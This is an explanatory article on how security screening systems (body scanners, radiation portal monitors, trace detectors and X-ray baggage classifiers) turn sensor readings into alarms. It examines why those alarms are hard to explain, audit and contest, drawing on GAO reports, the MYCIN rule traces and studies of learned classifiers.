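# Automated interpretation of sensor data in security screening: why its judgements are hard to audit and contest

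## How a sensor reading becomes an officer's decision

Automated interpretation of sensor data in security screening means using software to turn a physical measurement of a person, bag or vehicle into an alarm or risk rating that a human officer acts on. Airports use it in body scanners and baggage X-ray machines. Ports use it with radiation monitors, which count the particles coming off a passing truck. Border agencies have tried using it to identify lying travellers from their voices and faces. The software flags someone to an officer, who has the power to search or detain them.

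The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the country's airport checkpoints, screened an average of 1.6 million passengers a day from 2019 through 2021, according to *Aviation Security* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nobody can argue over individual alarms at that pace, so much depends on what people can find out about an alarm later and on whether anyone will listen to the person who set it off.

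Screening follows roughly the same steps whatever the sensor. The sensor takes a reading, and software extracts measured features from it, such as the pitch of a voice or the density of a patch in an X-ray image. A rule or a model combines the features into a score or a category. The system raises an alarm when the score or reading is above a set threshold. An alarm here means any output indicating that something in the reading needs an officer's attention, including a red or yellow risk rating. The officer then tries to find the cause with a pat-down, a swab or a bag search, which is called alarm resolution. Afterwards, all that remains is any record the agency kept and, if the person objects, a complaint.

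### One passenger in a body scanner

A passenger at a US airport has emptied her pockets and is waiting to be scanned. Under the procedures that GAO described in 2022, the first input comes from an officer, who looks at her and presses a blue or a pink button according to the gender she appears to be. (TSA was by then preparing an update with a single neutral button.) She raises her arms over her head and, as the archived TSA page *Advanced Imaging Technology* describes, keeps still for a few seconds while the machine forms an image. The machine uses non-ionizing radio-frequency energy, not X-rays, as BGR's *What TSA's Airport Security Body Scanners Actually See When They Scan You* explains.

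With older backscatter scanners, an officer in another room studied the image, and any irregularity led to an inspection. In the newer machines, no officer looks at the image. Automated target recognition software searches it for metallic and non-metallic objects under the clothing and marks the suspicious area on a generic human figure. TSA states that the figure is identical for all passengers, and that when there is no alarm the monitor shows "OK" and no figure.

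If the software marks a passenger's right thigh, the officer reads the location off the figure and pats down that area. TSA (2012) gave the example of an alarm indicating that something might be in a cargo pocket, which the officer then feels around to find out what it is. In some cases the officer also swabs her hands or belongings and tests the swab in a second machine for traces of explosive, so resolving one machine's alarm can depend on another machine's reading.

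If the officer finds nothing, the passenger is free to go. She knows that the machine alarmed and roughly where, mostly from where the officer searched her, but not whether the cause was a seam, a fold of cloth or her own anatomy. The officer may not know either. Officers told GAO that baggy clothing and sequins can set off the scanners, and lead officers at one airport said that anything differing from the "standard" in the algorithm will register as a potential threat. That is a working theory from people who use the machines, and it is probably a fair one, but it doesn't identify what caused a particular alarm.

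TSA adopted the generic figure to protect privacy, and it does, because nobody at the checkpoint sees an image of the passenger's body. But the figure also removes the detail that might have let an officer or the passenger work out what the software had reacted to.

A passenger who sets off the scanner has few options on the spot. A TSA spokesperson told Newsday that an alarm means a pat-down, and that a passenger cannot avoid it by taking off whatever triggered the scanner and asking for a second scan. She can ask for a private room, an officer of her own gender and a witness. GAO records one exception to the rule on rescanning, which TSA added to its procedures in June 2022. If the alarm falls on a sensitive area such as the groin or chest, and the passenger discloses a gender that does not match the button the officer pressed, the officer may scan again with the other button. In that case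 the passenger can correct an input to the judgement, which is rare in this field.

As of 2022, GAO found, TSA did not collect data across all its airports on how many scanner alarms occurred, where on the body they fell or how many pat-downs followed. It sent observers to a sample of airports each year to record alarm and pat-down rates for staffing purposes, but it had not designed that exercise to show whether some groups of passengers set off alarms more often than others. A pat-down settles whether a passenger is carrying something, but it leaves little evidence for anyone who later wants to know whether the alarm was justified. The passenger can still complain, though TSA could not tell GAO how many discrimination complaints had been found to have merit.

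### What an alarm costs

For most people, as for this passenger, an alarm means a few minutes' delay, being touched by a stranger and perhaps some embarrassment, which is less serious than an arrest. But the screening is compulsory. TSA does not admit a passenger who refuses to complete it, and it notifies law enforcement of the refusal.

At a border, the same kind of output informs a decision with more serious consequences. According to the patent application *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Kiosk for Automated Interviewing* (2013), discussed further below, an officer who has questioned a traveller must decide whether to admit the person and whether to quarantine or tax the goods. An alarm at that point can contribute to the traveller being detained for hours or refused entry.

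A representative of the Sikh Coalition, a US civil rights group, told a House committee in 2019 that turbans trigger the scanners so reliably that Sikhs are virtually guaranteed extra screening. According to GAO, the coalition was worried about the pat-downs and also about their effect on other passengers, who repeatedly see the same sort of person set off a purportedly neutral machine and draw conclusions from it. This damage builds up over many alarms, and an officer does not undo it by resolving each one politely and correctly.

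### Thresholds and errors

Many alarms are based on a number. In iBorderCtrl, a border system whose development the European Union funded between 2016 and 2019, the software calculated a probability of deception from subtle facial expressions, as Minkin and Brandner describe. Someone, or some procedure, has to set the threshold at which such a number should alert an officer.

The kiosk patent sets out the usual way of thinking about this choice, which comes from signal detection theory. Picture two overlapping bell curves along one axis. One shows the scores that harmless people produce, the other the scores of people who really have the thing the system is looking for. The threshold is a vertical line through both, and every score to its right raises an alarm. If S is the score and t the threshold, then

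detection rate = P(S > t | threat)

false alarm rate = P(S > t | harmless)

The detection rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless people or items that do. Moving the line to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. Where the curves overlap, no position of the line eliminates both missed threats and false alarms. Only a better measurement, one that separates the curves, can do that.

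A third quantity has nothing to do with the machine. The base rate is the share of all people or items screened that are real threats. An invented batch of 1,000 bags shows how the figures fit together:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a threat | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless bags | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All bags | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 9 out of 10, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. The base rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, which is surely far higher than the share of bags with a bomb in them at any real airport. Most of the alarms come from harmless bags because there are so many of them. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems* (2019) notes that many papers introducing such systems use signal detection theory to compare techniques without giving the base rate or the cost of errors.

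The false alarm rate includes both errors by the sensor or software and alarms in which the signal is real but its source is innocent, as when natural radioactivity in a load of ceramic tiles sets off a port's radiation monitor. Screeners call the second kind nuisance alarms. Repairs won't stop them, because the monitor is working as designed.

The kiosk patent also illustrates the trade-off between the two error rates. In a staged theft, some volunteers took a ring from a receptionist's desk and others took nothing. A laser then measured the pulse in their necks during an interview, in which the thieves tried to hide what they had done. The best-performing set of test questions, which was about the ring, flagged 77 percent of the thieves and 42 percent of the innocent volunteers. According to the patent, this "might be appropriate in a high-risk situation". That may be so, but it is a judgement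 about how much trouble to impose on innocent people, and pulse measurements cannot settle it. Anyone reviewing an alarm from such a system would need to know where the threshold was set and who set it.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

The step between the features and the threshold, where the software combines its measurements, is what people usually mean when they ask how the machine decides. This step can go wrong even when the measurements are good. *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening* makes this point about voice software whose truth-or-lie verdicts had performed no better than chance in earlier studies. Those studies had tested only the verdicts, so they left open whether the voice measurements were worthless or the product combined useful measurements badly.

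Developers can build this step in two main ways. One is to write the rules by hand, in the form "if this measurement exceeds that value, raise an alarm". Software that applies such rules to reach a recommendation is called an expert system, because the rules are meant to capture what a specialist knows. The other is to collect labelled examples, such as scans with and without a weapon, and have an algorithm find the rule that best separates them. The result is called a learned classifier, and it may apply a rule that nobody has written down or even thought of.

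The vocabulary is looser than this in security screening. The best-documented border kiosk is the University of Arizona's AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth-Assessment in Real-Time), in which a talking head on a screen questions a traveller while sensors record the response. The kiosk patent calls the core of such a machine an expert system because its developers worked with polygraph examiners to design both the branching script of questions and the algorithms that classify the answers. The name also fits the kiosk's role, since it gives an officer a recommendation much as a consulted specialist would. *Are Users Threatened by Credibility Assessment Systems?* (Elkins, Dunbar and colleagues, 2013) likewise uses the term "deception detection expert system" for the system it tested on 178 polygraph examiners and staff of Frontex, the EU's border agency.

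The same patent, however, proposes using machine learning to set the threshold, and lists neural networks and support vector machines among the candidate methods. A buyer who assumes that an "expert system" follows written rules may therefore be wrong. The term means that the designers consulted experts, whether or not anyone can read the resulting rule.

Some learned rules are easy to read. *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter* (Elkins, Derrick and Gariup, 2012) describes a simulated passport check on 37 border guards, four of whom played imposters carrying a visa with a false date of birth. A microphone measured voice quality, and an eye tracker measured how long each person looked at the date. An algorithm set cut-offs on these two measurements, producing a decision rule small enough to print as a diagram and, according to the paper, "very easy to interpret". The rule picked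 out all four imposters and wrongly flagged two other people. There is still little reason to trust it at a real border, because its only examples of imposters were four guards playing the part, and the paper reports no test of the finished rule on a new group.

### Explaining, auditing and contesting

People who worry about such systems tend to ask for transparency, a word that covers at least three separate demands. The first is for an explanation, which gives the reason for a judgement in terms a person can follow, such as the features, rule and threshold used. This requires a readable rule. The second is for an audit, in which someone reconstructs the judgement afterwards and checks it. This requires an audit trail, meaning stored readings, software versions, settings, outputs and officer actions. The third is for contestability, the practical ability of the affected person to challenge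 the judgement and have it reconsidered and corrected, which requires an official who is able and willing to change the result.

In two trials, in the winter of 2011–12 and in August 2012, the AVATAR kiosk interviewed 258 people at Nogales, Arizona, who were applying to a programme that gives pre-approved travellers a faster lane across the Mexican border. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes how the software colour-coded each answer. It compared the applicant's voice with their own baseline and marked the answer green if the readings were normal, orange if one vocal factor was anomalous, and red if more than one was. One of the developers told Scientific American that the kiosk was designed only to flag vocal anomalies that an officer might want to probe, not to indicate that anyone was lying.

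That explanation is unusually good, and short enough for an officer to repeat to an applicant, but it is incomplete. The report gives no figure for how large a deviation counts as an anomaly, and its results for the first trial include one answer rated yellow, which the stated rule cannot produce.

The trials did much worse on audit. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that decides on the applications, recorded and stored none of the data. The university's research centre held it and reported only aggregates. If an applicant had come back a month later to ask about a red answer, CBP would have had no record of it.

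The kiosk gave applicants no way to correct their answers. In the first trial, observers noted many cases in which an applicant said "yes" and the kiosk registered "no", or the reverse. One woman realised that she should have answered a question differently but found no way to go back. She could presumably tell the officer, since every applicant also spoke to one, and the stakes were low because taking part was voluntary and the kiosk did not affect whether an application succeeded. A version with real consequences would need to let applicants correct their answers.

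The trials also did not test whether the colour-coded risk ratings were accurate, which Nunamaker and colleagues left to later studies. In one interview during the second trial, the kiosk marked 16 of 21 answers as suspicious. Under the colour rule, this meant that some feature of the voice had strayed from the speaker's norm in each of those 16 answers. CBP had kept nothing that could show whether the cause was a lie, a sore throat or a badly adjusted microphone.

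## Systems built on written rules

Radiation portal monitors are among the simplest automated screening systems. People wrote their rule, which mostly compares one number with another, so their alarms ought to be easier to explain and check than most. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had 1,250 of them in October 2020 at seaports, land crossings, airports and mail facilities, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022). A vehicle or container passes between two sets of sensor panels. If the radiation exceeds a set threshold, the monitor triggers an alarm and the operator sends the vehicle to secondary screening, where officers have to identify what set off the alarm and assess whether it is a threat.

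### Counting gamma rays

The panels that detect gamma rays, the high-energy radiation that most radioactive materials give off, are slabs of plastic. Mengesha and Cohen (2011) explain in *Anomaly Metrics to Differentiate Threat Sources From Benign Sources* that a gamma ray produces a flash of light when it strikes the plastic. A light sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse, and a circuit counts the pulses. The plastic is cheap and fairly sensitive, but it gives only a rough measure of each gamma ray's energy, which is the best clue to which material the ray came from.

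The count is never zero, since the road, the soil and the surrounding concrete are all slightly radioactive. The monitor therefore measures this background between vehicles and counts again as a vehicle rolls through. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the background averages 1,000 counts per measurement. Radioactive decay is random, so the count wobbles even when nothing has changed. For counts like these the typical size of the wobble, the standard deviation, is the square root of the average, which here is about 32. A designer who wants few alarms from chance alone might put the threshold five of these spreads above the background:

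threshold = 1,000 + 5 × √1,000 ≈ 1,158

Chance would push a single background reading over that line about once in 3.5 million measurements. (A real monitor makes many comparisons for each vehicle, so it would alarm by chance more often than that.)

Now suppose a truck full of ceramic tiles arrives. The clay contains natural radioactive potassium and a little thorium, which add 300 counts and bring the reading to about 1,300. The tiles will set off the alarm almost every time, because only a random dip of nearly four spreads would bring the reading under the threshold, and that should happen about once in 25,000 passes. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues (2003) point out in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* that an alarm caused by random fluctuation is unlikely to recur when the vehicle passes a second monitor in secondary screening. For the tile truck, however, the second measurement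 will agree with the first.

Granite, fertiliser and cat litter can also set off radiation alarms. Mengesha and Cohen report that most alarms in the lanes for private cars at land borders come from medical isotopes, usually because the driver or a passenger has recently had treatment. An officer can resolve such an alarm by measuring the person away from the car, but the person may have to disclose a medical matter to the officer to continue the journey.

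Raising the threshold to twelve spreads, or about 1,379 counts, would let nearly all the tile trucks pass without an alarm. It would also let through anything else that added 300 counts, which is why Geelhood and colleagues preferred a different rule.

Their alternative uses what little energy information the plastic provides. The software sorts the pulses into energy bands and compares the bands. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 background counts fall in a lower band and 400 in a higher one, a ratio of 1.5. Tiles have much the same mix of energies as the background, which also comes largely from natural rock and soil. They might add 180 counts to the lower band and 120 to the higher, which leaves the ratio at 1.5. A source that also added 300 counts, but with 280 of them in the lower band, would raise the ratio to about 2.1 and look unusual.

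Another advantage of the ratio between bands is that it changes much less than the total count when a large truck enters. The truck blocks some of the radiation coming up from the road, so the total count dips, and a rule that compares it with the empty-lane background uses a baseline that is too high. *The Use of Energy Windowing to Discriminate SNM from NORM* (2006) describes several versions of the ratio method, which monitors in service were already using by then to reduce nuisance alarms.

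Someone still has to choose the bands, and even a fully written rule can contain numbers that its authors consider provisional. The software that Mengesha and Cohen modelled sorts pulses into 256 channels and groups those into nine bands, but they say that the best number and width of the bands remained an open question.

### Retuning the monitors port by port

Until 2014, CBP typically ran its monitors on universal settings that relied mainly on the total count. But cargo differs from place to place, so more harmless loads will cross a given threshold in some places than in others. Geelhood and colleagues had written in 2003 that the choice of threshold depends on the local traffic in naturally radioactive goods.

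Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) describes how the laboratory responded. The laboratory analysed the characteristics of each monitor and the cargo that passed through it, estimated the benefits of several settings and presented the options to CBP, which chose among them. Technicians then entered the new settings, which also gave more weight to the energy bands, at each monitor's annual calibration.

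By January 2016 the laboratory had retuned monitors at 26 seaports and 16 land crossings, along with the mobile units. It reported that alarms had fallen by an average of 78 percent at the seaports and 44 percent at the land crossings. By its figures, the retuning prevented more than 230,000 alarms a year, saved more than 57,000 hours of processing (about 15 minutes an alarm), and freed 88 officers for other work.

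These large effects suggest that a great many drivers had been waiting in secondary screening because of a setting that did not suit their port. But the figures come from the organisation that designed the retuning and calibrates the monitors. They also measure only the number of alarms, which can be reduced by making a monitor less sensitive. The laboratory states that the monitors also became better at detecting threats, but it gives no figure for this in its announcement.

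The claim is still plausible. In their 2003 paper, Geelhood and colleagues tested rules on records of real vehicles, to which they added simulated signals from threat materials. At the same false alarm rate, the simple total-count rule needed a threshold roughly four times as many spreads above its baseline as the energy-based rule did, and it missed many more of the simulated sources. A port that switches from the total-count rule to the energy-based rule could well get both fewer alarms and better detection. An outsider would need the detection figures from before and after the retuning to know whether this happened.

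Nuisance alarms persisted. CBP officials later told GAO that replacement monitors had produced more of them than planned in tests. HSToday, a trade publication, reported that CBP has since added machine-learning software to at least 60 seaport monitors.

### Matching a swab to a library

The machine that tests a swab from a passenger's hands also follows a rule that people wrote, but it compares the reading with a list of known substances. Most of these machines, called explosive trace detectors, use ion mobility spectrometry. The machine heats the swab so that any residue evaporates, gives the molecules an electric charge and uses an electric field to pull them through a tube of gas. Small, compact ions generally arrive sooner than large, spread-out ones. The software compares the arrival times with a library of times for known explosives. If a strong enough signal falls within the window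 allowed for one of them, the machine raises an alarm.

The window needs some width because the same substance arrives at slightly different times on different runs. Arrival time also gives fairly little information about a molecule. A harmless chemical similar in size and shape to an explosive can arrive within the explosive's window, and the software then reports a match. The rule has worked correctly, in the sense that the signal did fall within the window listed in the library for that explosive.

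Cook, Lapuma and colleagues (2010) measured how much a second property helps. They ran 100 combinations of explosives and interfering substances through a detector and got 21 false positives. When they first passed each sample through a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture's ingredients so that they reach the detector one at a time, they got one false positive. The comparison shows that many wrong matches occur because the detector measures too little, and that writing the matching rule more carefully would not remove them. It doesn't show how often innocent passengers set off alarms, since the researchers chose substances likely to cause confusion and every mixture contained an explosive. The extra step also takes time, which is short at a checkpoint.

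How strong a signal must be to count is a separate choice. Forbes and Najarro, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied it for a related detector that looks for traces of narcotics. In *Ion trap mobility spectrometry nuisance alarm threshold analysis for illicit narcotics*, they used curves that plot detections against false alarms to assess how well the instrument could tell drugs from residues already present in the environment. The right threshold on that approach depends partly on how dirty the surroundings are. So a passenger whose swab sets off an alarm would need to know not only the name of the substance in the library, but also how wide the window was, how strong her signal was, and which ordinary substances fall in the same place.

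### What a rule trace shows

Researchers began asking how software could explain a rule-based judgement long before any of these monitors reached a port, and the best-studied case comes from medicine. MYCIN was a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules taken from specialists, each with a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example in which two of the rules form a chain. Simplified, they read:

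- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
- Rule 003: if the blood culture came from a sterile source, and the organism matches a member of its family in certain properties, then it is probably that member (0.9).

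During a consultation, the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who wondered why this mattered could type WHY, and the program printed Rule 037 and marked which of the rule's conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 003, which used the organism's family to identify it. The doctor could also type HOW to see where an established fact had come from. The replies showed that the program had inferred the organism's need for oxygen from Rule 027, and that the doctor had entered the staining result in answer to question 11.

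A rule trace lists the rules that led to a conclusion and the facts that satisfied them. MYCIN could produce one because it recorded every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, including which condition had failed when a rule did not apply. The record of failed conditions let it explain why it had not reached some other conclusion, which is often what a person with a grievance wants to know.

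A trace for the tile truck would be much shorter. The background was 1,000 and the multiplier was 5, so the threshold was 1,158. The reading was 1,300, which set off the alarm. Few people stopped by an automated system get an account this complete.

### Clancey's objection

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later tried to use its rules to teach medical students. He expected this to be fairly routine because the program already produced explanations for doctors, but those explanations helped students very little. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982; journal version 1983) explains that a trace of the program's reasoning shows which rules it applied, but not why those rules are sound or why it applied them in that order.

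His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. A trace can show that the rule applies because the patient is six, but not that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, since nobody put that into the program. A doctor who knows the reason can deliberately break the rule to treat a dangerous infection, which is worse than black teeth, but a doctor who has only the rule can't tell whether breaking it would kill the child.

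The layout of the rules reflected other reasons that the rules did not state. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 just before it asked about alcoholism. The rule's author had put the age condition there so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank, but it looks like a medical claim about adults. Elsewhere the order was arbitrary, and the program considered one possibility before another only because its rule had a lower number. A reader of the trace could not tell a meaningful order from an accidental one.

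Clancey observes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of the article, that the strength numbers also generally mixed probability with judgements of cost and benefit. A high number might mean that a disease was likely or that it was too dangerous to overlook, without showing which.

The same is true of the multiplier in the portal monitor. CBP can calculate how often chance will produce a reading five spreads above the background, but choosing five over four or eight, like choosing any threshold, also involves a judgement about which errors to tolerate. In the trace for the tile truck, the 5 looks like another measurement.

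Clancey's criticism applies only partly to screening. He was worried about students who had to learn to diagnose patients by themselves, whereas a truck driver doesn't need to learn to run a port. The physics behind the monitor's rule is also far better understood than much of the medicine behind MYCIN's, and anyone can look up why random counts vary by their square root. But a driver or an auditor has no way to look up why the people in charge chose a particular multiplier or set of bands for a particular lane.

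### Can anyone actually read the rules?

The portal monitor's rule is written down, so no one needs to guess at its form. Port-by-port retuning spared drivers a huge number of needless alarms, but it also made particular alarms harder to explain. Under universal settings, one document could in principle have told everybody what the rule was. After retuning, the same load of tiles may set off an alarm in one port and pass in another, so an explanation has to refer to the settings of that monitor on that day.

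Those settings are generally not public. The laboratory's announcement describes the method but doesn't give the actual values for any monitor. The research behind the method is also partly closed, since Geelhood and colleagues relied on two internal reports, using data from a cargo facility in Detroit, that are marked Official Use Only. There is a sound reason for this secrecy, because a smuggler could learn from a published threshold how much radiation is too much. An auditor with the right clearance could still inspect the settings, but the driver would have to trust the auditor's conclusions.

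Monitors also apply more than one rule. *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles* discusses total counts, band counts, ratios between bands and the placement of the four panels as separate influences on the decision to alarm. An officer who knows only that the monitor alarmed can't tell which of these was responsible. The cause can even be in another lane. Geelhood and colleagues describe a strongly radioactive load setting off the monitors in several lanes at once, including those scanning innocent vehicles. Telling the driver of an innocent vehicle that the count exceeded the threshold would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain why. The officer can release that driver when a second monitor, away from the radioactive load, doesn't alarm.

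The reasons for choosing a setting can also be forgotten. When Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN's rules in a more explicit form, they needed many hours with the people who had written the rules, who were still available, to untangle them. CBP began installing its monitors soon after September 2001, and GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reported that they could keep working until at least 2030. Over nearly three decades, the people who chose a setting will retire or change jobs, and unless they wrote down their reasons, their successors will be afraid to change it.

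Writing down the reasons for rules would help, though perhaps less than it seems. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) had come to doubt that a rule has one objective justification to record. He thought it would be more useful to note what had gone wrong when the previous version was used. He also endorsed the view that a system is a "glass box" only in relation to the practices of the people who use it. On that view, a portal monitor can be transparent to the physicist who calibrates it and opaque to the officer beside it.

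Written rules still have the advantage that a person can rerun them by hand. Anyone with the background, the reading and the multiplier can use a calculator to confirm that the tile truck should have set off an alarm. If the arithmetic gives a different answer from the equipment, a setting was wrong or the equipment was faulty, and the checker can discover this without the manufacturer's code. An officer in secondary screening can also record a detailed energy spectrum for a specialist to re-examine.

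This only works if the agency keeps the right numbers, including the background, which is easily lost because the software recalculates it continually. Kuhn, Rowe and colleagues (2020), in *Detection And Mitigation Of X-ray Scanner Interference And Gamma-ray Background Suppression*, show that the measured background can be wrong when an X-ray scanner is operating nearby or something is shielding the panels. Suppose shielding briefly lowered the measured background from 1,000 to 850. The threshold would fall to about 996, and an ordinary reading of 1,000 would set off an alarm with nothing unusual in the lane. No one could detect this mistake from a record that held only the reading and the word "alarm". If the record also held the background, anyone who knew what the lane normally read would easily see the mistake.

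Rerunning a trace detector's match would similarly require the stored signal and the version of the library in use at the time. A rerun can only test whether the machine followed its rule, so it won't help the tile driver who thinks the threshold is set too low for his port. Still, people can check the output against a written rule, which is how a reader can spot the impossible yellow rating in the Nogales results.

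## Systems that learn from examples

A portal monitor can work from a few radiation counts because radiation is what the officers are looking for. A baggage X-ray measures nothing that corresponds so closely to a threat. Scissors can lie at any angle, under a laptop or across a belt buckle, and it would be very hard to write a rule that picks them out in every position and ignores everything else. Developers therefore use learned classifiers, which can handle such images, but nobody can inspect a classifier of this kind and see why it raised a particular alarm.

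### From staged bags to a box on the screen

*Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* (Liang, Sigman and colleagues, 2019) describes most of the process for one carry-on scanner. Duke University and the manufacturer Rapiscan did the work, and TSA paid for it. The team packed bags with clothes, shoes, electronics and toiletries, added a threat item to each, and scanned them from two directions. To save time, they reused bags for several scans, swapping the threat item and slightly changing the other contents. The resulting collection had about 13,800 images but only 182 different threat items.

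People then drew a box around the threat in each image and labelled it with a category: firearm, sharp object, blunt object or liquid. These labels define what counts as a correct answer in every later step. Even including handles in the boxes was a decision someone had to make. Packing, scanning and labelling took more than 400 hours of work.

The classifier itself was a convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of parameters, adds up the results and passes them on. Training sets the parameters. The algorithm runs a labelled scan through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. In its basic form, the adjustment is

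new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope of the error

If raising a parameter slightly would increase the error at a rate of 2, and the learning rate is 0.003, training lowers the parameter by 0.006. Liang and colleagues ran 200,000 steps of a refined version of this procedure for their more accurate detectors. They started with parameters from networks that others had trained on ordinary photographs, which reduced the number of X-ray examples they needed.

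An object detector has to locate an item as well as name it. The type that worked best here first lays thousands of reference boxes of various sizes over the image and scores each for whether it contains any object. It keeps the most promising boxes, gives each one a category and a confidence score, adjusts the edges and removes duplicates. The scanner's screen then shows the boxes with confidence scores above the threshold, drawn over the coloured image that officers normally use.

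Suppose a passenger's hair dryer gets a firearm score of 0.62. (All figures for this hair dryer are invented.) The officer sees no box if the threshold is 0.7, but the hair dryer sets off an alarm if it is 0.6. The choice of network matters too. Liang and colleagues trained four detectors on the same scans, and for one category of item the standard summary score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.41 for the fastest and 0.82 for the slowest. The fastest took 0.04 seconds per scan and the slowest 0.8 seconds, so a checkpoint that needs quicker results might reasonably choose a different network and get different alarms.

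TSA has since been buying computed tomography (CT) scanners, which combine X-ray readings from many angles into a three-dimensional image that an officer can rotate. It had installed 781 by October 2023, according to *Role of Technology in Aviation Security*, testimony to a House subcommittee by TSA officials Gould and Wilson (2023). The scanners could already run algorithms that detect explosives, and TSA and the manufacturers were developing others for knives and firearms. TSA also wants what it calls open architecture, in which one company can supply the detection algorithm for another company's machine. That should make updates quicker, but anyone investigating an alarm will also have to find out whose algorithm was running, and which version.

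### What the network picks up from its examples

Staged bags differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with threats. A developer who wants the network to work on real luggage might add thousands of scans from an actual checkpoint, safely assuming that almost none contains a threat. Every scan with a known threat then comes from the laboratory, and nearly every scan without one comes from the airport. The network can therefore reduce its error by recognising where a scan was made.

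*Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (2020) describes this shortcut and a way to block it. During training, two extra classifiers use the features extracted by the main network to predict which collection a scan came from. The main network is penalised when they succeed, which pushes it towards features that the two collections share. The method improved results for most threat categories on the labelled scans, but the paper does not report false alarm rates in real traffic, such as how often the system would flag a passenger's hair dryer.

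A change of scanner can do even more damage. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *STING-BEE*, trained several detectors on scans from their own machine and tested them on two public collections that other machines had produced. To judge a box, they used a standard measure of overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

Two 10-by-10 boxes offset by 3 units along one side share 70 of the 130 units of area they cover together, an overlap of 0.54. When the test required an overlap of at least 0.5, four established types of detector were right between 1.3 and 4.4 percent of the time, and the team's own model was right 8.7 percent of the time. These were research models rather than checkpoint products, and the collections also contained different makes of item, so the scanner wasn't the only difference. Still, the results suggest that software fitted to one machine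 may not work on another.

Developers can also manufacture examples. In *OneFocus*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers questions about baggage scans, and added 3,000 artificial images in which a threat item overlaps with other objects. X-rays pass through overlapping objects one after another, so averaging two pictures would make the overlap much too bright. If one object lets through 50 percent of the rays and another lets through 40 percent, together they let through 20 percent, but averaging would give 45 percent. Brightness falls exponentially with the amount of absorbing material, so the software adds the absorption of the two objects and then calculates the brightness.

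Those 3,000 images made up less than 6 percent of the collection. Including them raised the share of test questions the model answered correctly from 64.7 percent to 72.8 percent. A fairly small decision about training data therefore changed many of the model's answers.

### Rare threats at the radiation portal

Smuggled nuclear material is far rarer than guns in suitcases, and nobody can build a training set from real cases. Kangas, Keller and colleagues (2008), in *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors*, did much as Geelhood and colleagues had and inserted simulated threat signals into records from working monitors. (PVT is the plastic in the monitor's panels.) Their networks used the energy spectrum of a passing vehicle, whereas the older rule compares counts in a few broad bands. The researchers reported that the networks could reduce nuisance alarms,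 which would let operators raise the total-count threshold without losing sensitivity to materials of concern.

They also analysed which energy channels were most important to the networks. A physicist can use that analysis to check whether a network relies on sensible parts of the spectrum. But it only describes how the network behaves in general, so the driver of a tile truck couldn't use it to find out what had set off a particular alarm.

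The simulated threats are a more serious problem. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about the source, the shielding and the detector. If the same simulation supplies both the training and the test examples, the network scores well for learning those assumptions. Specialists call this mistake an "inverse crime". *Comparison of Supervised and Un-Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms for Threat Detection*, a technical report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such classifiers perform worse when the test threats don't match the simulation that trained them.

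The Los Alamos researchers therefore also tried anomaly detection. The software learns only what ordinary traffic looks like and raises an alarm when a vehicle departs from it, so it needs no examples of threats. But the explanation for an alarm is only that the vehicle was unusual, and a harmless load that rarely passes through the port will be unusual too.

With ERNIE (Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried to turn learned classifiers into a tool for border officers. *User Interface Design and Development* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013), an internship report on the project, describes how the system works. Software extracts features from the portal monitor's measurements, a learned model assesses them, and the officer receives a recommended action. The display also shows plots of the radiation readings. The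 team revised the display at least 12 times to address the concerns of the agencies involved.

Plots like these help an officer see, for instance, whether the radiation came from one end of the truck or from all of it. They show the data the model used but not how it weighted them. The internship report also gives no figures for ERNIE's performance. HSToday reported that some seaport monitors have since begun using machine-learning software, so drivers there may set off alarms based on rules the software learned from examples rather than rules written by people.

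### One setting for every body

Automated target recognition in a body scanner does much the same job as a baggage detector. It has to distinguish the body and clothing from anything else. Officers used to press a blue or pink button to choose a male or female setting, which presumably allowed for differences in anatomy. If the officer misjudged the passenger, or the passenger's body fit neither setting, the scanner could raise an alarm even though the passenger was carrying nothing.

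TSA finished replacing this software at about 340 airports in June 2023. The new version, which TSA calls the "low probability of false alarm" algorithm, has a single setting, so officers no longer need the buttons. According to TSA figures in a later GAO update on its recommendations, roughly 27 percent of passengers screened by the updated machines at about 20 airports in May and June 2023 received a pat-down, compared with about 52 percent in the previous year's assessment.

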